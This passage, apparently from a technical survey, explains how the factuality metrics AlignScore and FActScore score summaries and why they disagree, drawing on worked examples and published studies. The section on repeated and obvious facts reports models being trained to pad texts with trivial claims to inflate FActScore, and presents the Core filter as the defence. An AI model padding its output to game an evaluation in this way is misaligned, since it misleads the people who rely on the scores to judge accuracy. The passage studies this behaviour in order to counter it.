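where α is the share of the text's facts that are events. In the paper's worked example, the misleading story has three events and one description, all supported. Two of the three pairs of events are in the wrong order, so the order score is 1/3 and DoveScore is ¾ × 1 × ⅓ + ¼ × 1 = 0.5. FActScore would give the story full marks.

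When GPT-4o-mini ran every step of both metrics, DoveScore's average was 14.8 points higher than FActScore's. But it was only one point higher than the average GPT-4o-mini got by judging the whole text at once, and slightly lower on the hardest level. The order check therefore mostly restores information that was lost by splitting the text.

DoveScore also depends on the model working out the order in which events happened, which may differ from the order in which a text mentions them. A news summary often opens with the outcome and then explains what led to it. If the model went by the order of mention, DoveScore would give a correct summary a lower score.

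### Repeated and obvious facts

FActScore weights every fact equally, so adding statements that are almost certain to be true can raise a text's score. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained Mistral 7B and the much weaker GPT-2, from 2019, to do this. They wrote example biographies in two styles and used them to generate more examples for training. One style stated the obvious ("Adil Rami has life"), and the other repeated one easy fact in many forms ("Adil Rami plays football", "Adil Rami's profession is football").

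They also developed Core, a filter that goes between splitting and judging. On biographies, the scores with and without it were:

| Text | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary biographies | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, obvious facts | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repeated facts | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious facts | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repeated facts | 35.4% | 5.4% |

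When GPT-2 stated the obvious, it scored 28 points higher than Mistral did with ordinary biographies. Repetition didn't help GPT-2 as much, probably because a model has to know at least one true fact about a person before it can repeat it.

Padding can also hide errors. Jiang and colleagues took biographies, made about half of their supported facts false, and added obvious or repeated statements. With enough padding, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals. In one version of the test, fewer than ten added sentences were enough. With Core, the altered biographies never scored higher than the originals.

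AlignScore has a similar weakness, but FActScore's penalty for short texts makes the problem worse. The bridge summary has six facts, five of them supported, and scores 0.43 after the penalty. Suppose it also said that Harlow Ltd is a company, that the council exists, that the bridge will cost money and that construction will take time. It would then have ten facts, enough to avoid the penalty, and nine of them would be supported. Its score would rise to 0.90, even though it still placed Harlow Ltd in York.

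Core selects facts as follows:

1. Split the text into facts as usual.
2. Use an entailment model to check whether each fact follows from the sentence it came from.
3. Compare all pairs of facts, and mark a pair if either fact entails the other.
4. Give each fact a weight that reflects how informative it is.
5. Find the set of facts with the highest total weight. The set can't contain both facts from a marked pair, and at least a chosen share of its facts must have passed step 2.
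6. Send only these facts to the judge, and calculate the share that the knowledge source supports.

For step 4, the user or a language model writes statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X is a person" and "X breathes". Another model estimates how probable each fact is given each of these statements. If c is the fact and h is one of the statements, the weight is

w(c) = minₕ [−log P(c | h)]

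A fact with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of about 0.1, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets about 4.6. If one of the statements entails the fact, Core makes the weight slightly negative, so step 5 leaves the fact out.

The weights also determine which version of a repeated fact Core keeps. FActScore's splitter might split a sentence about the astronaut Michael Collins into four facts: that he was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he held this role on Apollo 11, and that he did so in 1969. Each fact entails the ones before it, so Core keeps only one, normally the last, because it contains the most information.

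This makes Core strict, so Core can remove some of the partial credit that splitting sentences was meant to give. If the biography wrongly gave the year as 1968, FActScore would accept three of the four facts, while Core would keep only the wrong one and give the sentence zero.

Core doesn't fix a bad list of facts either. When Huang and colleagues applied it to MedScore's facts, it removed about 40% of them across the 300 medical answers. In the three answers they checked by hand, the number of facts fell from 39 to 26, but the valid share rose only from 71.8% to 73.1%, because Core discarded valid and invalid facts at about the same rate. Core is most useful when a model might have learned to write in ways that raise its score, for example because its developers use FActScore in training.

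### What a text leaves out

A fact that a text leaves out doesn't enter FActScore's formula, so omitting it costs nothing.

Min and colleagues give the example of a ChatGPT-style biography of Mary I of England that has high factual precision but doesn't let a reader follow the most important part of the story. It says that she was queen from 1553, that her father annulled his marriage to her mother, and that she lost her place in the line of succession. It then says that her half-brother Edward succeeded their father and that she had to live with being declared illegitimate. It never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

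Reporting the number of facts alongside the score would show when an answer is very short. It wouldn't help with the Mary I biography, which contains plenty of facts but lacks an important one. To detect that omission, a metric needs a list of facts the text should have included. For a summary, someone would have to decide which of the source's facts are important enough to list.

Some omissions also make a text misleading. Suppose the council had approved the bridge on condition that it passed a safety review. "The council approved the bridge" leaves out the condition, but a judge that checks this fact alone would probably accept it. The human annotators in the FActScore study had to reject such half-truths, but the automatic judge is prompted only to label the fact true or false.

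The same gap matters in medicine, where an answer can be accurate and still lack a warning that the patient needs. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that MedScore can't detect such omissions.

### Missing evidence

The model judging the facts can also make mistakes when the list of facts is sound. In a sample of 30 mistakes ChatGPT made as the judge, most occurred because the retrieved passages lacked the needed evidence. Better search would not always prevent these mistakes, because confirming that a page doesn't mention something can require reading all of it. In two of the 30, the fact was unclear without its context.

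Missing evidence can push a score in either direction. ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly facts it wrongly accepted. In the MedScore study, a version of Mistral judged facts against medical literature, and missing passages mainly led it to wrongly reject facts. It also wrongly accepted some vague claims because many passages seemed relevant to them. A user therefore can't correct for missing evidence by adding a fixed amount to every score.

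Sometimes the knowledge source doesn't contain the evidence for a true fact. Min and colleagues looked up 30 unsupported facts elsewhere on the web and found that three were true. One was the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which they found on Google Books but not in Wikipedia. If 10% of all ChatGPT's unsupported facts were true, counting them as supported would raise its score of 58.3 by about 3 points. The real effect could be quite different, since the sample included only people whom Wikipedia covers less fully. The three verdicts were still correct by FActScore's definition, which concerns support in a chosen source rather than truth.

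### Judges that rely on what they already know

A judge may have the right evidence and still answer from what it learned in training, as LLaMA apparently did when it accepted the claim that the Canadian architect Samuel Oboh was Nigerian. This is hard to detect with ordinary documents because they usually agree with what the judge learned in training, so it could give the right answer without using them.

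Ramprasad and Wallace separated the two with ConflictBank, a collection of facts from Wikipedia. Each fact comes with a false variant and a document written to support that variant. This gave them four combinations:

| | Summary that matches the document | Summary that doesn't match |
|---|---|---|
| Original document | True and supported | False and unsupported |
| Altered document | False but supported | True but unsupported |

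GPT-4o-mini scored how consistent each summary was with its document. A judge that used only the document would do equally well on both rows.

GPT-4o-mini preferred the unsupported summary in 0.2% of cases with the original documents and 3.1% with the altered ones. The average gap between the scores for supported and unsupported summaries also narrowed by a statistically significant amount (p < 0.001).

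GPT-4o-mini therefore followed the document in the great majority of cases, even when the document was wrong. The model's prior knowledge is a likely reason for the remaining difference, but the documents may also have contributed, since an article altered to support a false claim may be less coherent than the original or still contain hints of the true version.

FActScore's error rate could be higher than the 3.1% found for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini scored whole summaries, and Ramprasad and Wallace counted a mistake only when the wrong summary scored higher. FActScore's judge accepts or rejects one fact at a time, so it could accept a true but unsupported fact even if it would have scored the supported version higher.

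The risk is greatest for summaries of fiction, disputed claims and recent events, where the source is most likely to contradict what a model learned in training. Users can run a small version of the same test by changing a few well-known facts in their own sources and checking whether the judge still accepts claims that state the original facts.

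## When the two metrics reach opposite verdicts on the same summary

The bridge summary with the wrong city scored 0.52 in the AlignScore example and 0.83 with FActScore. Someone who accepts summaries that score above 0.7 would reject it on AlignScore and accept it on FActScore, although both metrics found only the same error. The scores differ because the error affected one of the two sentences that AlignScore averaged over, but only one of the six facts that FActScore averaged over.

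The examples below use invented or calculated numbers for illustration, except where a named study measured them. Their FActScores leave out the penalty for short texts unless noted.

### Comparing the formulas

An idealised AlignScore makes the comparison exact. Suppose the alignment function gives 1 to a sentence if the source supports all its facts, and 0 to any other sentence. If sentence j contains mⱼ facts and the source supports kⱼ of them, then

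idealised AlignScore = share of sentences in which kⱼ = mⱼ

FActScore = Σⱼ kⱼ / Σⱼ mⱼ

For the bridge summary these are 1/2 and 5/6.

A sentence with three true facts and one false one adds nothing to the idealised AlignScore but gets partial credit from FActScore. AlignScore can therefore be the higher of the two only if some sentences contain more facts than others. AlignScore gives every sentence the same weight, while FActScore counts a sentence with five facts five times as much as a sentence with one. AlignScore is higher when the sentences with many facts are much less accurate than those with few.

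Now suppose that each fact is right with probability p, independently of the others, and that every sentence has m facts. The expected FActScore is p. A sentence is free of errors only if all m facts are right, so the expected AlignScore is pᵐ. ChatGPT's biographies in the FActScore study had 4.4 facts per sentence, which gives the last column here:

| Expected FActScore (p) | Expected AlignScore, 2 facts per sentence | Expected AlignScore, 4.4 facts per sentence |
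|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.37 |
| 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

With 4.4 facts per sentence, the gap is widest when p is about 0.65. It almost vanishes when nearly every fact is right.

Real errors cluster in the same sentences, which narrows the gap between the two scores. Min and colleagues found that 58% of the facts in ChatGPT's biographies were supported. If the errors had been independent, about 89% of the sentences would have mixed supported and unsupported facts. Only 40% did, and the rest were entirely right or entirely wrong. If sentences were about equally long and half the facts in the mixed ones were supported, roughly 38% of the sentences had no errors. The idealised AlignScore would then be 0.38, compared with 0.09 if errors were independent.

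The two formulas give the same score when every sentence is either entirely correct or entirely wrong and all the sentences are the same length.

Unlike the ideal model, the trained one often gives a high score to a sentence with a small error, as with the archduchess's misspelt name, and it seldom gives a correct sentence exactly 1. If it averages 0.95 on correct sentences and 0.40 on sentences with an error, then for p = 0.9 and 4.4 facts per sentence, the expected AlignScore rises from 0.63 to 0.75, still well below 0.90.

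### A reversed ranking

Two scores on different scales can differ without any real disagreement, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do. But AlignScore and FActScore can also disagree about which of two summaries is better:

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | Four, with four facts each | Three with one fact each, one with five |
| False facts | One in each of two sentences | All five in the long sentence |
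| Idealised AlignScore | 2/4 = 0.50 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| FActScore | 14/16 = 0.875 | 3/8 = 0.375 |

AlignScore ranks B first and FActScore ranks A first, and neither ranking is a mistake. A claim picked at random from A is much more likely to be true than one from B, but A has two sentences that need an editor's attention and B has only one. FActScore's default penalty would widen the difference by lowering B's score to 0.29, because B has only eight facts.

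The reversal depends on how much the alignment function lowers a sentence's score for a single error. Suppose it gives 0.95 to every correct sentence and 0.02 to B's false one, so that B scores 0.72. If the two faulty sentences in A get 0.40 each, A scores 0.68 and B stays ahead. If they get 0.60 each, A scores 0.78 and ranks above B, as it does under FActScore.

Saxena, Tang and Keller (2025), in *End-to-End Long Document Summarization using Gradient Caching*, report a real reversal. They scored summaries of film scripts and of whole books by several systems, including two earlier methods for long texts, Unlimiformer and SLED:

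| System and source | AlignScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimiformer, film scripts | 31.39 | 44.00 |
| SLED, film scripts | 32.25 | 41.10 |
| Unlimiformer, books | 35.00 | 39.30 |
| SLED, books | 36.92 | 37.70 |

SLED has a higher AlignScore than Unlimiformer on both collections, but a lower FActScore. This may be due to the texts used for checking rather than the formulas. Saxena and colleagues used AlignScore to check summaries against the script or book, but used FActScore to check them against a human-written summary of it. A true detail that the human writer left out would count as unsupported, so this version of FActScore partly measures whether a system chose the same content as a person. The differences between the two systems are small, from 0.9 to 2.9 points. The paper's own system scored highest on both metrics and both collections.

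Converting FActScore's verdicts on facts into verdicts on sentences can show whether counting alone explains a conflict. *DeepFact* (2026) does this to compare fact-level checkers with its own sentence-level checker. It labels a sentence contradictory if any fact in it is contradictory, inconclusive if none is contradictory but at least one is inconclusive, and supported otherwise. It then classes both contradictory and inconclusive sentences as "unsupported".

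Applying this rule to FActScore's verdicts gives the bridge summary 0.50, Summary A 0.50 and Summary B 0.75, the same as the idealised AlignScores. If a real AlignScore is close to the converted FActScore, and the two metrics mark down the same sentences, the conflict came from how the metrics count; otherwise, their verdicts differ on what the source supports.

### Partial credit or none

The arithmetic reflects a disagreement about whether a partly wrong text deserves any credit. Min and colleagues argue that it does. In their opening example, the source supports 66.7% of the facts in one biography and 10% in another. A rule that requires every fact to have support gives both a 0, although the first is clearly more accurate. They also considered a "partially supported" label for sentences, but thought people would apply it too subjectively.

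In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) argue that in an audit, one false statement may invalidate a whole output, so faithfulness works "more like a conjunction over claims than an average". Their detector splits a text into single claims, as FActScore does, but flags the whole text if the evidence against any claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it.

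That rule would reject the bridge summary because the source contradicts "York". It would also reject both A and B if the source contradicts their false facts, which removes the conflict but doesn't help choose between them. Partial credit is more useful for comparing systems, while the strict rule is more useful for deciding whether to publish a summary. AlignScore falls between the two because it is strict within a sentence and lenient across sentences.

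### True statements that are not in the source

The metrics can also conflict when they use different grounding texts. Suppose we correct "York" to "Leeds" in the bridge summary and add the sentence "Leeds is a city in West Yorkshire". AlignScore then checks the summary against the news article, while FActScore checks it against Wikipedia, which has a page on Leeds but nothing on the bridge or on Harlow Ltd.

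AlignScore might give the three sentences 0.96, 0.95 and 0.05, for an average of 0.65. FActScore would find support in Wikipedia for only two of the eight facts, that Leeds is a city and that it is in West Yorkshire, and would give 0.25. Wikipedia fully supports only the third sentence, which has the lowest AlignScore.

The two metrics can therefore disagree in either direction. A true addition from general knowledge lowers AlignScore and raises this version of FActScore. Local or recent news that the summary reports faithfully raises AlignScore and lowers FActScore, since Wikipedia often lacks it.

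AlignScore's verdict is the relevant one for checking whether the summary keeps to its source. FActScore's is more relevant to whether the statements are true, but only as far as Wikipedia covers the subject. Oukelmoun and colleagues consider these tasks so different that they left FActScore out of their comparison of detectors. Rerunning FActScore with the source article in place of Wikipedia shows whether the metrics disagreed because they were checking against different texts.

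It isn't always clear whether a summary adds information or makes an acceptable inference. The Kentucky example from Zha and colleagues depends on knowing that Kentucky is in the US. Similarly, a model might label "Harlow Ltd is based in West Yorkshire" as supported by an article that mentions only Leeds.

### Distant evidence and wrong connections

In the earlier example, where the evidence was in different chunks, AlignScore gave only 0.20 to the correct sentence "Harlow Ltd will build the £12 million bridge". FActScore would split the sentence into one fact about the builder and one about the price, retrieve passages for each, and probably mark both as supported, giving the correct score of 1.0.

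Long sources give this more chances to happen. The film scripts that Saxena and colleagues used average about 36,000 tokens, enough for roughly 100 chunks, and the books average about 139,000, enough for roughly 400.

Suppose instead that the article describes two bridges, a £12 million road bridge and a cheaper footbridge that Harlow Ltd will build. The sentence is now false, because it says Harlow Ltd will build the road bridge. Its AlignScore could still be 0.20 and its FActScore 1.0, since one passage supports the price of "the bridge" and another supports its builder. This time AlignScore's verdict is right. The scores alone can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to check whether both passages are about the same bridge.

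Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, found the same fault in biographies of people who share a name. They collected 500 such names and gave language models Wikipedia passages that could come from several people's pages. One Llama 2 biography of Dick Hanley combined a swimmer's 1936 birth date with an American football figure's 1970 death date. Each fact has support on one man's page or the other's, so the biography's FActScore is 100%.

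D-FActScore, a modified version of FActScore, first groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person. It then checks each group against only the Wikipedia page that best matches it. A biography that blended three men called John Hemming scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore. When people did the labelling, D-FActScore was 8% to 16% lower than FActScore for two open models.

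Whether AlignScore would catch a blend depends on which facts share a sentence. The Hemming biography's last sentence joined one man's school to another man's physics degree, so a chunk about either man would support only half of it. If the school and the degree had been in separate sentences, a different chunk could have supported each one, and both metrics might have given high scores.

Connecting words have a similar effect. In "The council approved the bridge because Harlow Ltd is based in Leeds", both parts are true, but the source doesn't link them. FActScore's splitter may list only the approval and the firm's location, which gives a score of 2/2. AlignScore receives the whole sentence, including "because", so it may mark it down. AlignScore is the better guide to whether the source supports the link, while FActScore's list shows that the separate facts are true.

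AlignScore loses this advantage when the false link spans several sentences. On long stories, a low AlignScore with a high FActScore is weak evidence of a misleading order, because correct summaries often got the same pair of scores in Zheng and colleagues' test. They suggest that AlignScore did slightly better than FActScore because it checks whole sentences rather than smaller atomic facts.

### Changed names and numbers

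A small change to a name can sharply lower FActScore while AlignScore stays high. Misspelling the archduchess's name as "Mari Louze" in the sentence about her age when she married Napoleon barely lowered AlignScore. FActScore's splitter usually repeats the subject's name in each fact, so the misspelling would appear in both the fact about her age and the fact about her marriage. The score would be 0 if the judge took the name to be a different person's and rejected both facts, or 1 if it treated the misspelling as a typing error and accepted both.

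People also have trouble telling similar names apart. About 5% of the disagreements between annotators in the FActScore study involved two different people or things, such as Carlos J. Alfonso and Carlos Alfonso.

A wrong date usually makes fewer facts false. In one of Min and colleagues' examples, PerplexityAI wrote that the mixed martial artist Glover Teixeira became an American citizen on 25 November 2023, but Wikipedia dates this to November 2020. If the splitter separates the citizenship from the date, FActScore gives the sentence 1/2. The idealised AlignScore gives it 0, but the real score might barely drop if the model doesn't detect the wrong year. A changed number, date or name accounted for ten of the 30 unsupported PerplexityAI facts in the study's sample.

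Changing only the format of a number can produce the opposite conflict. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a missing comma sharply lowered the AlignScore, but a language model judge would probably treat "2000 ft" and "2,000 ft" as the same height and accept the fact. FActScore would then be right, because the value hasn't changed.

Neither overall score shows which kind of error lowered it. *CHI* points out that with single scores of this kind, a summary with three wrong names can get the same result as one with three wrong numbers, although the two may need different corrections.

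### Filler sentences and repeated facts

Padding affects the two metrics differently because AlignScore counts sentences and FActScore counts facts. Here are three edits to the original bridge summary, all of which leave the false "York" in place:

| Edit | Idealised AlignScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 = 0.50 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Add a separate sentence with one true fact | 2/3 = 0.67 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
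| Add six true facts to the faulty sentence | 1/2 = 0.50 | 11/12 = 0.92 |
| Split the faulty sentence into three, with one fact each | 3/4 = 0.75 | 5/6 = 0.83 |

Adding a short sentence to the summary raises AlignScore by 0.17 but FActScore by only 0.02. Adding facts to the faulty sentence raises FActScore without changing AlignScore, even if the additions are all the same fact in six different wordings.

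The last edit changes where the sentences end but not the facts they contain, yet AlignScore rises by half. AlignScore should therefore be higher for a writer who uses short sentences than for one who uses long sentences, even if both make the same errors. If every sentence contained exactly one fact, the idealised AlignScore and FActScore would be equal.

Verdicts on sentences with no real content are harder to predict. AlignScore can give these sentences high scores, while FActScore's splitter would probably turn them into facts that the judge has to label true or false. In the human study, PerplexityAI's remark that little information is available about Zamfir Arbore counted as an unsupported fact.

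VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, might leave out such a remark. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) describes FActScore's splitting method as specific to biographies, so it is worth checking how the method treats filler in a news summary.

Adding true statements to a summary hardly changes AlignScore's lowest sentence score or FActScore's list of rejected facts, so for a padded summary they are better guides than either metric's overall score.

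### Probabilities, labels and cut-offs

AlignScore keeps the model's uncertainty in the score, while FActScore turns each judgement into true or false. Suppose a summary has three sentences with one fact each, and the source implies each fact without stating it. If the alignment function gives every sentence 0.55, AlignScore is 0.55. A FActScore judge with the same probabilities would answer "True" three times, for a score of 1.0. If the probabilities were 0.45 instead, AlignScore would drop to 0.45 and FActScore to 0.

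A small change in the judge's confidence can thus move FActScore from one extreme to the other. AlignScore's middling score is the better warning that the support is doubtful. But a middling score can also come from averaging a good sentence with a bad one, as in the bridge summary, so one has to check the sentence scores. FActScore's yes-or-no labels are easier to use when someone needs a list of facts to correct.

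Cut-offs can also cause conflict, because the same number isn't equally strict on both metrics. In the model with independent errors and 4.4 facts per sentence, an AlignScore of 0.5 corresponds to about 85% of the facts being right, while a FActScore of 0.5 corresponds to 50%. This conversion changes with sentence length and with how the errors cluster.

Ye and colleagues faced this problem when they combined two other metrics, SummaC and a measure of sentence similarity, to choose training examples. They considered the scores not directly comparable, so they recorded only which of two summaries each metric scored higher, and kept the pairs that both metrics ranked in the same order. Doing the same with AlignScore and FActScore would work around their different scales, but it would discard the pair of Summaries A and B, which the two metrics rank in opposite orders.

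FActScore's default penalty for short texts can by itself reverse which metric gives a summary the higher score. With the penalty, the bridge summary's FActScore (0.43) falls below its AlignScore (0.52). Anyone comparing the two scores should check this setting before looking for a cause in the summary.

### Causes of conflict and what to inspect

This table shows tendencies, and several causes can affect the same summary. "High" and "low" describe the affected sentence or facts unless the entry mentions the total.

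| Cause | Likely AlignScore result | Likely FActScore result | What to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One false fact in a sentence with several true ones | Low, unless the model overlooks the error | Mostly high, with one fact rejected | The rejected fact and the score of its sentence |
| Many false facts in one long sentence, with short true sentences around it | High total | Low total | The number of facts in each sentence |
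| True addition missing from the source, with Wikipedia as FActScore's knowledge source | Low | High | Whether the source contains the statement |
| Faithful statement missing from Wikipedia, with Wikipedia as FActScore's knowledge source | High | Low | FActScore's result with the source as its knowledge source |
| Evidence in distant chunks | Low | High | The passages for each fact, and whether they concern the same thing |
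| True facts wrongly connected within a sentence | Often low | High | Words such as "because" and "after", and whom each fact is about |
| True events in a misleading order across sentences | Often low, but also for correct summaries | High | The order of events in the source |
| Slightly changed name | Often high | Low if the judge notices, otherwise high | The spelling of each name in the source |
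| Same number in a different format | Sometimes very low | High | The value and its unit |
| Short, true filler sentences | Clearly higher total | Slightly higher total | The lowest sentence score |
| Repeated facts inside a faulty sentence | Little change | Higher total | The list of facts without repetitions |
| Support that is doubtful or only implied | Middling | Close to 0 or 1 | The judge's probabilities, if available, and both cut-offs |
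| Fewer than ten facts, with FActScore's default penalty | No effect | Lower total | The score without the penalty |

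## How often factuality metrics disagree in tests

Most of the conflicts described so far came from invented examples, which show how AlignScore and FActScore can disagree but not how often they do. In *X-FACTOR*, Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022) noted that nobody had yet analysed in detail how well factuality metrics agree. They examined how tuning a summarizer to do well on one metric changes its scores on others.

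Some later studies check whether metrics reject the same summaries or claims, and others check whether metrics rank summarization systems in the same order. Metrics agree more easily on the ranking, because mistakes on single summaries can cancel out in a system's average.

### AlignScore and FActScore on the same summaries

The most direct comparison comes from Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *FIZZ*. They ran both metrics on news summaries from the AggreFact benchmark, which people had labelled consistent or inconsistent. They replaced Wikipedia with the source article as FActScore's knowledge source and chose the cut-offs on separate validation data. These are the balanced accuracies, with 95% confidence intervals:

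| Summaries | AlignScore | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Longer news summaries (AggreFact-CNN) | 62.5% ± 3.3 | 60.8% ± 3.2 |
| One-sentence news summaries (AggreFact-XSum) | 69.6% ± 1.7 | 68.0% ± 2.0 |

AlignScore was slightly ahead on both sets, but the differences are within the margins of error.

Two metrics can be about equally accurate and still disagree often. On the longer summaries, AlignScore was wrong 37.5% of the time and FActScore 39.2%, when consistent and inconsistent summaries are given equal weight. With those error rates, they could disagree on anywhere from about 2% of the summaries, if they made nearly all their mistakes on the same ones, to about 77%, if they never made the same mistake.

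It is unclear whether the judge in Yang and colleagues' test received the source document. They call it a "No-context LM", which in Min and colleagues' paper means a judge that receives no passages and answers from memory, but the FIZZ paper describes it as checking facts against the source document. If the judge didn't receive the document, the test probably understates FActScore's accuracy.

In *STORYSUMM*, Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tested AlignScore and FABLES, a metric closely related to FActScore, on summaries of short stories from Reddit. FABLES uses ChatGPT to split a summary into claims and GPT-4 to judge each one, and it accepts the summary only if every claim passes.

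FABLES accepted 53% of all 96 summaries. AlignScore, with a cut-off tuned on 33 of them, accepted 70% of the other 63, which formed the test set. Among the other checkers, the share accepted ranged from 18% for a MiniCheck model to 97% for the language model Mixtral. A developer could conclude that the summarizers were almost always faithful or rarely faithful, depending on the checker.

People disagreed widely too. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk accepted 97% of the summaries, those on Upwork accepted 64%, and the researchers accepted 45%. Subbiah and colleagues combined the genuine errors from three methods of human checking and counted 37.5% of the summaries as faithful. Against these final labels, FABLES had a balanced accuracy of 65.3% on the full set, and AlignScore had 54.6% on the test set.

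### Whether checkers flag the same claims

Godbole and Jia studied disagreement between checkers in more detail. They used the LLM-AggreFact benchmark and counted the four parts of RAGTruth separately, which made 14 datasets. The five checkers were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo and three MiniCheck models, the largest of which is Bespoke-7B. They did not include AlignScore or FActScore, but an appendix has some AlignScore results.

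The two best checkers had similar average balanced accuracies, 77.4% for Bespoke-7B and 76.2% for GPT-4-turbo. For each dataset, Godbole and Jia took the claims that at least one of the two flagged as unsupported and calculated the share that both flagged. This overlap was below 50% on five datasets and below 65% on nine.

Two checkers can agree on most claims even when the sets of claims they flag have a low overlap. Suppose each flags 20 of 100 claims, and ten of those are the same. Together they flag 30 claims, so the overlap is 10/30, or 33%, yet they give the same verdict on 80 claims. The low overlap matters most to someone who reads the flagged claims to learn what a system gets wrong, since each checker would point to different errors. Overlap was lower on the nine datasets where fewer than a quarter of the claims were unsupported. False alarms probably make up more of the flags there,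 and two checkers may raise different ones.

On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-7B had almost the same balanced accuracy (60.8% and 60.0%), but GPT-4-turbo more often accepted unsupported claims, while Bespoke-7B more often rejected supported ones. GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, compared with 53% and 67% for Bespoke-7B.

With the same cut-off of 0.5 on every dataset, AlignScore was too lenient on some and too strict on others. On AggreFact-CNN, it accepted 93% of the inconsistent summaries and rejected under 2% of the consistent ones. On WiCE, a set of Wikipedia claims, it accepted only 14% of the unsupported claims but rejected 51% of the supported ones.

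*Factual Dialogue Summarization via Learning from Large Language Models* (2024) reports that AlignScore correlated well with human labels of dialogue summaries in most tests but not on the FacEval dataset. It leaves the explanation to later work.

### Copied text, paraphrases and chunks

Godbole and Jia found two patterns in the checkers' mistakes, the first of which concerns wording. They grouped claims by the share of their word pairs that also occur in the source. Among the summaries and long answers that copied most, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims. The checkers also rejected many supported claims that shared few word pairs with the source. They may therefore overrate systems that copy and underrate systems that paraphrase correctly.

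Godbole and Jia also ran Bespoke-7B, which can process a long document whole, with and without splitting the document into chunks of about 500 words. On documents longer than that, splitting lowered the share of claims the model accepted by an average of 6 percentage points.

On most datasets, balanced accuracy changed by about three points or less, because the chunked version rejected more unsupported claims as well as more supported ones. On WiCE, balanced accuracy fell from 85.5% to 76.9%, and the share of supported claims that Bespoke-7B accepted fell from 84% to 63%. Chunking may therefore also explain some of AlignScore's strictness on WiCE.

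To find the claims that chunking affects most, Godbole and Jia calculated

R2-diff = P(whole document) − highest P(single chunk)

where P is the share of the claim's word pairs that occur in the text. The sentence "Harlow Ltd will build the £12 million bridge" has seven word pairs. If the whole article contains five of them but no chunk contains more than three, R2-diff is 2/7, or about 0.29.

When R2-diff was above zero, chunking changed more than 10% of the verdicts from supported to unsupported on eight of 11 datasets. Changes in the other direction stayed below 5%. R2-diff takes little compute, so users can calculate it on their own documents before choosing a metric that splits the source.

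### Estimating how many errors a system makes

Many users care less about single claims than about how often a summarizer makes mistakes. The checkers disagreed about this too. These are the results for one summarizer in TofuEval-MediaSum, a set of dialogue summaries:

| Checked by | Unsupported claims | Summaries with an unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| People | 19.2% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 6.3% | 19.2% |
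| GPT-3.5-turbo | 13.7% | 37.5% |
| Bespoke-7B | 15.7% | 40.4% |
| MiniCheck-FT5 | 24.8% | 64.4% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 31.4% | 78.8% |

All five checkers had balanced accuracies between 66% and 72% on this dataset. The gap widens in the last column because one flagged claim is enough to reject a whole summary.

No checker erred in the same direction on every dataset. GPT-4-turbo found too few errors in these summaries but too many in RAGTruth's answers to search queries. A user therefore needs human labels for some of any new material to correct a checker's estimate on it.

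Godbole and Jia tested three such corrections with Bespoke-7B on RAGTruth, which contains text from six systems. They used the human labels for one system to calibrate the checker, estimated the error rates of the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn.

The first correction leaves the cut-off alone and adjusts the final estimate:

corrected rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

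A checker's detection rate is the share of unsupported claims it flags, and its false alarm rate is the share of supported claims it flags. If a checker with a detection rate of 80% and a false alarm rate of 20% flags 30% of a system's claims, the corrected error rate is (30 − 20)/(80 − 20), or about 17%.

The other two corrections move the cut-off. One picks the cut-off at which the checker's error rate for the calibration system matches the human one. The other picks the cut-off with the highest balanced accuracy. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

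| Part of RAGTruth | No correction | Formula | Cut-off that matches the error rate | Cut-off with the best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/DM) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search queries | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Tuning the cut-off to match the error rate was the only method that helped on all four parts. Tuning it for balanced accuracy made every estimate worse. Balanced accuracy gives the few unsupported claims as much total weight as the many supported ones, so the cut-off that maximizes it can produce many false alarms.

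The formula failed badly when the calibration system made few mistakes. In the CNN/DM summaries, people found only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims unsupported, too few to estimate a detection rate. Estimates calibrated on that system were off by an average of 65.6 points.

Users can change AlignScore's cut-off, but if FActScore's judge returns only "True" or "False", the formula is the only one of the three that applies.

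### Ranking systems

A checker's estimates of error rates can be wrong for every system and still rank the systems correctly if they are all off by a similar amount. Godbole and Jia tested this on eight datasets. For each pair of systems, they checked whether the human labels showed a statistically significant difference in error rates, and whether the checker's verdicts did.

On average, GPT-4-turbo got 26% of the pairs wrong and Bespoke-7B got 20%, though Bespoke-7B's figures in the paper's appendix average about 23%. AlignScore's figures also average about 23%, so it compared systems about as well as the other two, although its balanced accuracy on single claims was about 6 points lower.

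When a checker got a pair of systems wrong, it usually found a significant difference where people found none, or missed one that people found. In TofuEval-MediaSum, for example, the human labels showed no significant difference in any of the 15 pairs, but GPT-4-turbo's verdicts showed significant differences in five of them. The appendix lists only one case where a checker reversed the human ranking of a pair, which was MiniCheck-RoBERTa on RAGTruth's answers to search queries. Each dataset had at most six systems, many of them similar in quality, so the percentages are rough.

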